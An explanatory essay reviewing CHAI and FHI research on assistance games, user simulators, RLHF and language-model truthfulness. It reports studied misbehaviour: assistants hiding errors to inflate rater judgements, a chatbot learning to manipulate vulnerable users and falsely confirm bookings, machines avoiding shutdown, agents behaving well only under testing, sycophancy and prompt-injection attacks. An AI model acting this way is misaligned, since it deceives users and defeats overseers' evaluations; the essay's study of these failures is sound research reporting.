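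The researchers then removed the network's memory, rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and gave it extra training on correct placement. These changes raised its share of the house to 7.2%. But the researchers point out that rewarding an assistant only for its own work no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because it could gain by keeping the human from building.

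### Planning with a predicted human

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by tree search, which means trying out sequences of moves in simulation before choosing one. A tree search has to know where each move leads and what it is worth. In chess the rules give both. In an assistance game the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on a goal the assistant can't see, so AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict them. From the history of the game so far, the network produces four outputs:

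- a probability for each action the assistant might take, which guides the search;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- for every cell, a probability that the blueprint has each type of block there;
- a probability for each action the human might take next.

At each simulated step, the search picks an assistant action, favouring those that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, works out the resulting world and adds both actions to the imagined history h′. Then it estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals:

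R̂ = Σ_θ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) · p(θ | h′)

When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program uses that estimate to update the scores of the actions that led there. After many such simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search chose most often.

If the network gives a probability of 0.7 that an empty cell should contain stone, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At a probability of 0.4, the expected reward would be −0.2, and waiting would be better. The network also revises its prediction of the blueprint as the imagined history grows, which is a learned approximation of the belief update in the theory. The search can therefore take into account that the human's next block may show what belongs in the cell.

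Training alternates between playing games and improving the network. The network learns to imitate the search's choices and predict the reward that followed. It also learns to predict the true blueprint and the human's actions, which the training program has on record. An assistant that misplaces a block therefore learns which block belonged there, whereas under PPO it would have learned only that its score fell. The goal predictor tended to overfit to the latest houses, so the researchers added a penalty for moving far from its earlier predictions. In a smaller test, the share of the house built by the assistant fell from 25% to 18% without this penalty, and to about zero without the network's memory.

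These are averages over 1,000 games with houses the assistant had not seen in training. The human here is a program that imitates recorded players, and the table counts only its placing and breaking actions.

| Assistant | Goal completed | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
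| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well with the search switched off after training, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during the game.

### From simulated humans to real ones

The group compared eight simulated humans before choosing one. Two only maximised reward, and they built much faster than people and predicted human actions badly. Three imitated five people recorded over 18 sessions. These predicted the next action well, but small errors accumulated, and the best finished only 71% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people. The last three combined imitation with a search for reward. The one the group chose finished 91% and predicted actions nearly as well as the imitators.

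The researchers trained an assistant with each simulated human and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with reward maximisers did worst, and those trained with the combined models generally did best. This supports the theoretical concern that a machine will misread people if it assumes they are rational.

The chosen model builds better than the one in the table. Alone, it completed 90.0% of the goal in 245 actions. With an AssistanceZero assistant, it completed 92.6% in 179 actions, and the assistant built 26%.

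The group also trained a comparison assistant by a method like the early stages of language-model training. It learned to predict 10,000 simulated building sessions without seeing the blueprint, and then to imitate a human expert helping other players. It built only about 3% of the house, but it had just nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from, so this is weak evidence about imitation in general. The group didn't test RLHF, partly because a rater can hardly judge whether one step left is better than one step up. They therefore still support their claim that assistance games improve on RLHF with argument rather than experiment.

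In a study that followed, sixteen people each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after a player corrected AssistanceZero by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it went on to break others like them. The sample was small, but the gap between the two AI assistants' ratings is well outside the margins of error. A bigger limitation is that every participant had an exact blueprint of what they were supposed to want, which people using a chatbot rarely have.

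### A recipe for language models

AssistanceZero involved no language model, so on its own it continued earlier research rather than adapting it to language models. However, the paper ends by proposing an extension to conversations, in which the actions are messages and the state is the conversation so far. The hidden goal is a written task description from a large collection of things people might want done. A language model, perhaps further trained on real chats, is given the description and plays the user, and the assistant sees only what this user writes. When the user ends the conversation, another language model uses the description to judge whether the assistant completed the task. For a coding assistant, hidden test cases could replace this judge.

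Laidlaw and colleagues expect such training to produce assistants that ask more clarifying questions and deceive less, the same advantages they claim for assistance games in general. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still score badly, because the judge is given the task and is as capable as the assistant.

I think this gives the judge a difficult job. A language model reading a conversation can be fooled, unlike the Minecraft program that compares the house with the blueprint. Suppose the task is to write a short history essay with accurate references, and the assistant invents a reference that looks right. If the judge doesn't check it, training will strengthen the habit of inventing references. Knowing the task helps a judge notice an irrelevant answer, but not a plausible false statement. Test cases are harder to pass with a wrong answer, but they reward only what someone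 thought to test.

The simulated user could also be too cooperative. Developers train language models to be good assistants, and a good assistant playing a user tends to write clear, complete requests. Real users type as little as they can and are sometimes confusing. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which proposes models trained specifically to imitate users, warns that overly cooperative simulators make assistants look better than they are. They could also undermine the recipe, because the assistant has no reason to learn to ask questions if the first message already explains the whole task. A simulated user with endless patience for questions would instead teach the assistant to ask too many, which people would find tiresome.

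### Tests with language models

The closest later test is *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), a Berkeley study that used some of the centre's computing resources. The researchers gave a simulated user a hidden intent, such as rewriting a text concisely, and had it talk with a small assistant for up to five exchanges. Two language models that were given the intent then scored the conversation. The researchers used these scores to train the assistant by reinforcement learning, without AssistanceZero's tree search or explicit goal predictions.

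The researchers kept the judges and the starting assistant the same and changed only the simulated user. One version was an ordinary model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model trained further on what real users had written to chatbots. In a study, 283 people each worked on a writing task with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at every turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The one trained with the more realistic user won 58.1%.

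When the researchers tested the first assistant with the simulator used to train it, its score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But it had learned to do well with that one simulator, and hardly any of the improvement carried over to people. A larger, more capable role-playing model did not significantly improve results on a benchmark of real requests, whereas a larger realistic simulator did. So developers can't count on better language models alone to model the human well.

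These results only partly support the recipe. The realistic simulator helped most with open-ended work such as creative writing, and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. A language model wrote the hidden intents by summarizing old conversations, so they probably left out wishes that the users never expressed. The main comparison was between simulators, so it can't show whether the recipe beats RLHF or reduces deception.

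*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports a further experiment, in which the simulated user supplies the reward. Small assistants trained this way satisfied more items on a checklist of good responses than assistants trained with a separate judge, and the training needed much less computation. But this method removes the protection that Laidlaw and colleagues wanted from a separate judge, because an assistant can now earn the reward by fooling the simulated user.

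### Empowering the user

Another Berkeley project, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), does not try to infer the user's goal. It trains coding assistants to increase the user's empowerment, which is roughly how much the user's actions affect what happens later. A programmer typing a predictable line has little influence over the program, because almost anyone would have typed the same thing. The assistant should write that line and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

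To find these stopping points, the researchers took existing programs, cut each at a random place and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that followed. They trained the assistant on the longest continuation that satisfied

−log₂ p(continuation | program so far) < η

where η is a threshold that the researchers choose. With η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above about 80%. If the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, the first four together come to 83% and the fifth brings the total down to 33%, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and stop.

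The method needs no human ratings and models the human only with an ordinary language model's predictions. To test it, a language model simulated a programmer who could accept or reject suggestions on 554 competitive programming problems. With an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the simulated programmer solved 17.6% of the problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative training method or setting.

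Eighteen people then tried two assistants on a programming task, one trained for empowerment and an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Most (78%) said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the untrained model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. But it also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so each person accepted about 17 suggestions from it and 21 from the untrained model. They probably preferred it because they had fewer bad suggestions to read. The study also used a much looser threshold, η = 4, which allows continuations with a probability as low as about 6%, so it is not a strict test of the idea that an assistant should write only what is obvious.

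Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of assistance games that uses the user's influence as a proxy for the unknown reward. This makes the problem much easier, but the assistant no longer tries to find out what the user wants. Predictable text can also be wrong, since it can include common mistakes, and the researchers did not remove failed solutions from the training programs. They tested only small, self-contained problems, where the right stopping points may be easier to find than in a large software project.

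### Learning when to ask an expert

An assistant that does try to learn the goal needs to know when to ask. Most learning algorithms improve by trying everything and seeing what works, which is unacceptable if one mistake could be fatal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor instead. The agent's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

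Plaut and colleagues first proved that, in general, an agent must keep asking its mentor for help at a constant rate or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. They then showed that if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, the agent can become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. The proof assumes that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, which lets the agent apply old answers to new cases. In this 2024 work, they measured the agent's safety against the mentor's, so an agent with a careless mentor would be careless too. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to environments where the agent's actions have permanent effects.

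Experiments have been less encouraging. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways for an agent to decide when to hand control to an expert, in 19 games and simulated robot tasks. The agent had trained alone on easier or different versions of the tasks, and each request for help carried a penalty. No method performed best in more than three of the 19. Asking for help at random, at a suitable rate, often did better than methods that estimated the agent's confidence or detected unfamiliar situations.

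Danesh, then an intern at the Berkeley centre, and colleagues also trained a decision rule with access to the expert and the test tasks, to see what was achievable. It usually did better with the raw view of the environment than with only the agent's internal signals. They conclude that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't develop a readily usable estimate of its own uncertainty, which deference in assistance games depends on. But the experts were programs and the agents were not chatbots, so it's unclear how far the finding applies to language models. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) studies the question in language-model agents that play Minecraft and learn to call on a human expert when they get stuck.

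### Use by AI companies

No major developer is known to have trained its assistants by solving assistance games. This is only weak evidence that none does, because companies publish little about their post-training. Parts of the method are common in research. Suh and colleagues cite about ten earlier papers that use role-playing simulated users, though few of these start from the theory of assistance games. The field is small. The *Assistance games, assistive agents* entry in Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, lists five publications, and Russell or his Berkeley colleague Anca Dragan co-authored four of them.

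*Introducing CodeAssist* presented a free coding assistant from Gensyn, a smaller company, as an early demonstration of assistance games. An unchanged language model wrote the code, and a small model used the lines a user kept or deleted to learn when and how to help. Gensyn has since stopped maintaining the assistant.

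## Language-model research and public advocacy at the Berkeley centre

While a few Berkeley researchers tried to make assistance games practical, others at the centre began to study language models directly. The centre's stated aim stayed the same. In 2020 it was to reorient AI research towards provably beneficial systems. Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022) kept that wording, and the 2023 edition changed only a few words. The *Our Research* page on CHAI's current website describes the centre's purpose as "re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles".

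The repetition in 2022 is weak evidence of a deliberate choice, because Russell and his staff copied much of the text from 2020. The 2022 edition still covers the centre's "first four years" and refers readers to a section on future plans that it doesn't contain. The 2023 edition is better evidence, since Russell wrote it six months after the release of ChatGPT. He called the release a turning point, but mainly as a reason to do more on regulation. His five headings for the year's research were assistance games, recommender systems, adversarial robustness, cooperation among several agents, and social impacts. He cited language models as an example of what was wrong with AI, because nobody designs their inner workings or knows how they perform a task.

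### Counting the papers

The centre's publications changed slowly, though more than its aim did. Its researchers published 54 papers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. Of those that Russell lists by title, two are mainly about language models, both with Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student, as lead author. One introduced MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects that became a standard test of language models, and the other tested models' moral judgement. The centre's researchers published 32 papers from May 2022 to April 2023, and language models appear in only one of the listed titles, that of a working paper comparing them with people at predicting the next word.

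The dblp list of Russell's own papers, under *Stuart Russell 0001*, gives a consistent series for the following years. The count below includes papers whose titles show they are mainly about language models, including models that also take images. Many papers appear first as preprints and later at conferences, so the two halves of the table overlap. The figures for 2025 run to November.

| Year | Conference papers | On language models | Preprints | On language models |
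|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2023 | 8 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3 | 17 | 3 |
| 2025 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 5 |

None of his nine conference papers from 2021 qualifies either. The three preprints from 2023 all appeared in September or later, at least nine months after ChatGPT's release, so they were a response to a change that everyone could see.

A rule based on titles misses some relevant work. Two more conference papers from 2024 are about training on human feedback and would raise that year's figure to five. The title of the 2025 paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* gives little indication that it is about the penalty in RLHF that keeps a model close to its starting point. The table also covers only one professor. CHAI's bibliography, *Research*, includes 2023 papers by other members on the limits of RLHF and on whether language-model agents behave unethically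 to score points in text adventure games.

Most of the papers in the table study how language models fail or how they work internally. *Tensor Trust* presents an online game in which players wrote instructions to protect a model's secret and tried to break other players' defences. The game produced more than 100,000 examples of prompt injection, an attack that inserts new instructions into a model's input. Another paper explains why a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". A third describes a way to read simple facts from a model's internal activity. These readings can remain accurate even when an attack makes the model's answer false.

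This is ordinary language-model safety research, and it doesn't depend on assistance games. By the definitions used here, the centre added a line of work rather than pivoting, because its agenda didn't change and most of Russell's papers were still about other subjects. The papers that do extend the centre's earlier ideas are mostly about human feedback.

### When raters see only part of what happened

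Raters in RLHF often judge work they can't fully inspect. For example, a language model may run commands on a computer while the rater sees only the model's summary or part of the log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, worked out what RLHF rewards in this situation.

In their model, a full sequence of events s has a true value G(s), but the rater sees only an observation o. She has beliefs about which events could have produced o, and she judges it by the average value of those events:

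G_obs(o) = E[ G(s) | o ]

She then chooses between two observations by the usual logistic rule. Training on her choices makes the assistant maximise the average value she attributes to its work, which can differ from the true value.

Suppose an assistant succeeds in half of its attempts to install a program. A working installation is worth 10. A failure is worth 0 if the user sees an error message and −4 if she finds out only later. The assistant can report errors or hide them, and a hidden failure leaves the same clean log as a success. If the rater thinks a clean log means a 90% chance of success, she values that log at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 8.6. The assistant could also print a long, detailed log after each success, which would remove her doubt but reduce the value by 1 because it takes time to read.

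| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value in the rater's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reports errors | 5 | 4.3 |
| Hides errors | 3 | 8.6 |
| Reports errors and prints a long log after success | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Under RLHF, the policy that hides errors scores highest by a wide margin, although it is the worst of the three. Without it, the policy that produces an unnecessary log would still score higher than the best policy. Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation, meaning that a policy looks better by making the rater overestimate the result. They call the second overjustification, meaning that a policy gives up real value to correct an underestimate.

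They prove that these are the only two ways for RLHF to go wrong in their model. For any policy, the rater's average judgement minus the true average value equals her average overestimate minus her average underestimate. If she prefers a worse policy to the best one, the gap between judgement and truth must be larger for the worse policy, so her average overestimate must be larger or her average underestimate smaller.

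Making the rater more suspicious helps less than one might expect. Suppose she learns that only half of clean logs come from successes, which is correct for an assistant that hides every error. She then values a clean log at 3. Hiding errors still earns the assistant 3 on average, while reporting them earns 1.5, because she also marks down an honest assistant's clean logs. The incentive to hide errors disappears only if she thinks a clean log has less than a 2/7 chance (about 29%) of coming from a success. Letting her see the errors would work much better.

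The developer could instead try to correct for what the rater can't see by modelling her beliefs and working backwards to the true values. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes works, but that in other cases no amount of feedback is enough. In the example, the developer can learn from her choices only that a clean log is worth 8.6 more than an error message. That fits a success worth 10 and a hidden failure worth −4, but it fits a success worth 9 and a hidden failure worth 5 equally well. If the second pair were the true values, hiding errors would be right.

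The theorem is about policies that perfectly maximise the rater's judgement, and it assumes that her beliefs stay fixed. Real training stops well short of the maximum, and raters can learn to run the program before they approve it. "Deceptive" also does not imply intent here. A model that has never represented the rater's beliefs can learn to suppress error messages because clean logs earned more reward.

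Assistance games have a related problem. In the original game, both players see the whole state, an assumption that Berkeley researchers dropped in two 2025 papers. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that a machine may avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational, if it has seen something the human hasn't. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* shows that the best assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human sees, for example to learn the human's preferences from the reaction. In both papers the machine shares the human's goal, so in theory the interference serves the human. But an outside observer would find it hard to distinguish from harmful interference, which weakens the claim that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive.

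### Learning which users to manipulate

Before turning to language models, the Berkeley group studied how recommender systems, which choose what people see online, can change their users. In 2022 Micah Carroll, a doctoral student, and colleagues published a method for estimating whether such a system would shift people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Training a chatbot on ratings from its own users creates the same incentive. Unlike a paid rater, who has no personal stake in the answer, a user may give a thumbs-up because the answer flattered her or told her what she hoped to hear.

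Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be helpful and safe. Another language model played users talking to it and rated the conversations. The researchers repeatedly collected conversations and trained Llama towards the highly rated ones and away from the poorly rated ones. They used four settings: therapy-like chats, help with bookings, advice on whether to do something risky, and political questions.

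The model learned harmful strategies in all four settings. When the booking system failed, the model told users that their booking had gone through. In the therapy setting, it encouraged a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the working week. The simulated users approved of these strategies because they rated the conversation before any consequences occurred.

In a further experiment, only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. A model that treated all users alike would gain from manipulation only if the extra approval from each vulnerable user were more than 49 times the loss from each of the others (0.98/0.02). A model that can tell them apart loses no approval from the other 98%, so any extra approval from the vulnerable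 users is a net gain.

Such behaviour is also hard to detect. A developer who read 100 random conversations would see about two with vulnerable users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly did not detect the change. Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data and using another language model to discard conversations that looked manipulative. Both methods helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

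The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. It also used user feedback as the only reward, whereas companies combine it with other signals. But a milder problem soon appeared in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

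Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth, can also come from paid raters, since the reward model may learn that agreement scores well. Henry Papadatos, a visiting master's student, and Rachel Freedman, a doctoral student at the centre, presented a way to reduce it in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a simple detector, called a linear probe, on the reward model's internal activity and subtracted its sycophancy score from the reward. Choosing responses by the corrected reward made several open models less sycophantic. CHAI presents this as a general method for behaviour that RLHF doesn't discourage enough. Training the probe requires examples of the behaviour, so the method can't correct a fault nobody has noticed.

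The right answer is less clear on political questions. In 2025, Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the centre, proposed a practical definition of neutrality, under which a model is neutral on a disputed issue if people on each side approve of its answers equally, and as highly as possible. Developers can measure this with surveys, without first deciding who is right. However, if one side rejects a well-established fact, an answer that pleases both sides equally may have to be vague about it.

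### What imitation teaches a model

Russell worries that a language model trained to predict human writing may acquire human aims and pursue them itself. People write, for example, to sell something, win an argument or persuade someone to marry them, and he argues that a model may learn such aims because they help determine the next word. As a possible example, he has cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a journalist in 2023 that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

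He raised the same objection in 2016, using the example of a robot that watches a person drink coffee and ends up wanting coffee. Some human goals, such as limiting climate change, would be acceptable in a machine. Others make sense only for the person who has them, and a machine that wanted to be rich or elected would compete with people instead of helping them.

A pretrained network can continue text by people with opposite aims, so it can predict a goal without having it. Post-training then pushes the network towards one character, and the concern applies mainly to whatever aims that character keeps. Russell doesn't claim to know whether language models have goals of their own. He told CNN in April 2023 that he had asked Microsoft researchers this about GPT-4, and that they had no idea. He considers that ignorance a reason not to release such a system.

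### The case for proof and the defeat of the Go programs

In 2024, Michael Cohen (then a postdoctoral researcher at the centre), Russell and colleagues published *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* in *Science*, and CHAI featured the article on its website. It explains why testing, the usual way to find out whether a system is safe, could fail for agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods. An agent that can tell it is being tested has a reason to behave well until the test is over, but a test so realistic that the agent can't tell gives it real opportunities to do harm. The article concludes that governments should forbid anyone to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

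Russell argued instead, in the 2023 progress report, that it must be possible to prove that a system will work in both expected and unexpected situations. The centre had already held a workshop on this in Berkeley on 7–9 October 2022, about seven weeks before ChatGPT's release. It was the centre's first workshop with government funding, which came from the US National Science Foundation. The 51 participants included specialists in programming languages, control theory and safety engineering as well as AI, and their task was to draft a research agenda for AI systems that people can verify.

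A month later, researchers from the centre and elsewhere published an attack on KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. They had trained a second program solely to beat it. The first version was easy to object to because it made KataGo end games too early under a scoring rule that human players don't normally use. The researchers then found a better attack, in which the second program gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. This attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the technique and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

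In the progress report, Russell called the attack on the Go program KataGo "a silly strategy that no human would fall for". He took it as evidence that such programs don't really understand Go, and that every deep-learning system, including language models, has severe weaknesses that nobody can predict. The result does show that a system can perform very well on average and still fail completely against an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. KataGo remained vulnerable even after training against the attack.

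The argument is weaker when extended to language models, because results from one game program can't establish how every other network behaves. The centre's research on prompt injection is more direct evidence that language models share the problem. Showing that testing misses flaws also doesn't show that proof is a practical replacement.

### Whether anyone can prove a large network safe

The common reply to Russell is that proofs about large networks are not feasible. Researchers can prove simple properties of small networks, for instance that slight changes to a particular image won't change the label the network gives it. The work grows very quickly with the size of the network, and a modern language model has many billions of parameters. Even with unlimited computing power, researchers would need a mathematical definition of what to prove, and there is none for a property like "doesn't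 manipulate the user".

People close to the centre had recognised these difficulties long before. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, listed obstacles that included modelling an environment full of people, stating requirements formally, and describing systems that keep learning. Sadigh was then a doctoral student at Berkeley. In 2020 Russell cited the paper as important for the centre's plans.

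His answer is that the proof needn't cover the network. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Russell and 16 co-authors describe systems with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system's behaviour against both. In a controller for an insulin pump, for example, the world model would predict how a patient's blood sugar responds to a dose, and the specification would set a safe range. A neural network could then suggest doses by any method, provided the verifier approved each one before the pump delivered it. The verifier can be small and simple enough for people to trust.

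This answers the objection about size, but the other one remains. If the world model is wrong about the patient, the dose may still kill her even though the proof is valid. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has models of bodies or societies accurate enough for proofs to give strong guarantees about the world. The approach looks practical for software and some machines, where engineers can write down the requirements, but a general assistant that advises people about their health, money and marriages has no such requirements to check. Assistance games have the same weakness, since their guarantees hold only if the machine's model of the human is right.

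Supporters don't always mention the conditions. *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025), a citation for Russell from AAAI, the main American AI society, says the key result is that machines solving assistance games are provably beneficial to people. Russell does state in his own reports that the result is conditional.

### From a pause to a prohibition

Russell thinks governments should act before researchers solve the technical problem. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and thousands of others also signed. No laboratory paused, but the letter brought Russell a great deal of attention, and the progress report lists more than 20 interviews and articles from the next two months.

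He also advised governments. On 14 April 2023 alone, he met the staff of three US senators. That July he told a Senate subcommittee that people should have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, that no algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human, and that systems should have an off switch. He wanted regulators to take rule-breaking systems off the market. In later talks he described several such rules as red lines: an AI system must not copy itself without permission, break into other computers or help anyone make biological weapons. Developers would have to show in advance that their systems won't cross these lines.

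Red lines make proof more manageable, because "does not copy itself" is far easier to define than "benefits humanity". They also put the burden of proof on the company. Russell says that if a company can't show its model will obey such a simple rule, that is the company's problem and no reason to drop the rule. In practice, a strict version would keep every current language model off the market, since no developer can offer such a guarantee. Russell regards this as the purpose of the rule, although critics consider it a decisive objection.

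Some of his proposals are much more modest. In 2023 he argued with Alistair Knott, Yoshua Bengio and others that a company should release a model that generates text or images only if it also provides a reliable tool for detecting the model's output. According to the progress report, he played a decisive part in getting recommender systems classed as "high-risk" in the European Union's AI Act. The European Parliament added the largest platforms' recommender systems to the high-risk list in its June 2023 draft, but the final 2024 law left them out.

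In February 2025 the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell leads, held its first conference in Paris. In October he went further than asking for a pause and signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. He said this was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. In interviews that year he suggested that an acceptable risk of human extinction from AI would be about one in 100 million per year. Some heads of AI companies have estimated the overall risk at 10% or more. Spread over a century, a 10% risk would be about 100,000 times his annual limit.

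At an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell told the news agency AFP that AI companies were in an arms race their leaders couldn't leave on their own, so governments had to stop it. He said it was a dereliction of duty for governments to let private firms gamble with everyone's lives.

### Where people went

While Russell was calling for restraints on AI companies, some of his former students were joining them. CHAI's *Our People* page lists 15 former doctoral students. Five went to large AI companies, five to non-profit AI safety organisations, three to university faculties and two to other firms.

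The three professors all left in the earlier period. Sadigh went to Stanford after finishing her doctorate in 2017. Jaime Fernández Fisac and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had developed much of the theory of assistance games, started at Princeton and MIT in July 2021. Shah joined DeepMind after graduating in 2020. Of the people who left from 2022 onwards, Hendrycks (2022) became director of the Center for AI Safety, Adam Gleave (2023) founded the research organisation FAR AI, and Chan had moved to METR, which tests language models for dangerous abilities, by January 2023. Michael Dennis (2023) joined DeepMind, Smitha Milli (2022) went to Meta, and Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer (both 2024) went to OpenAI. This list is incomplete and omits Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, but it shows a clear drift away from universities.

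Some researchers who left the centre continued to work on its ideas. The website of Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT lists a 2025 paper, *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, which clearly extends the centre's older theory to language models. The paper replaces the theory's fixed set of possible goals with goals written in ordinary language, and uses a language model to estimate which of them fit what a person has said.

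Two of the centre's founding professors also took senior posts in industry. Dragan has led work on AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind since early 2024. Amazon hired Pieter Abbeel and other founders of his robotics company in August 2024, and in December 2025 it put him in charge of research on its most advanced models. Both have kept their Berkeley affiliations but have less time for students.

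The newer faculty members have different interests. Emma Pierson uses machine learning to study inequality and health care, and Serina Chang uses AI to study human behaviour and inform public policy. The centre also appointed the political scientist Brian Judge as a full-time policy fellow in May 2022 and advertised a policy internship in 2024.

The centre sought research interns for 2026, with a deadline of 5 October 2025. According to Effective Altruism's *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, each intern works with a mentor on a research project, preferably in Berkeley, and most projects lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author. The advertised subject, "human-compatible AI", is broad enough to cover either assistance games or language models, so the choice rests largely with the mentors.

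## Research on language models at the Future of Humanity Institute

Only a few researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) worked directly on language models. Between September 2021 and May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Owain Evans and colleagues at Oxford published a test of whether models answer questions truthfully, a proposal for rules against AI falsehoods, and a way to train a model to state its confidence.

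The institute's researchers needed OpenAI's help to study language models. OpenAI gave them academic access to GPT-3, and one of its researchers, Jacob Hilton, co-wrote both experimental papers. The institute as a whole did not shift its focus to language models. Its other new projects at the time, by Sandberg's account, were a programme on digital minds, led by Robert Long, and Sandberg's own study of the limits of what future civilisations could achieve.

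### A test built from common mistakes

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to provoke false answers that language models learn from human text, which they called imitative falsehoods. The questions cover subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, even when it is false. If many web pages say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a better predictor will give that answer a higher probability. A model may also answer falsely because it has learned too little. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, when the correct answer is 152,643. A larger model with more training should make fewer mistakes of this second kind.

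For TruthfulQA, the researchers first wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model and removed those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions. They used that experience to write 380 more, which they didn't test on the model first.

The researchers themselves gave each answer a truth score from 0 to 1, roughly the probability that it was true, and counted answers scoring at least 0.5 as true. An answer was truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model could score 100% by replying "No comment" to everything. They therefore also scored whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question.

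| Who answered | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truthful answers | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Human | 94% | 93% | 87% |

The human score of 94% comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each. Another outsider, choosing the true answer from each pair, disagreed with the researchers on 7 out of 100 questions, so 94% is about as high as the test can reliably measure.

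The finding that attracted most attention was that larger models were less truthful, but most of the decline came from small models giving more answers that were true but uninformative. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In the results table, 22.8% of the smallest model's answers were true but uninformative, compared with 2.2% of the largest model's. Among informative answers alone, about 20% of the smallest model's were true and about 19% of the largest model's.

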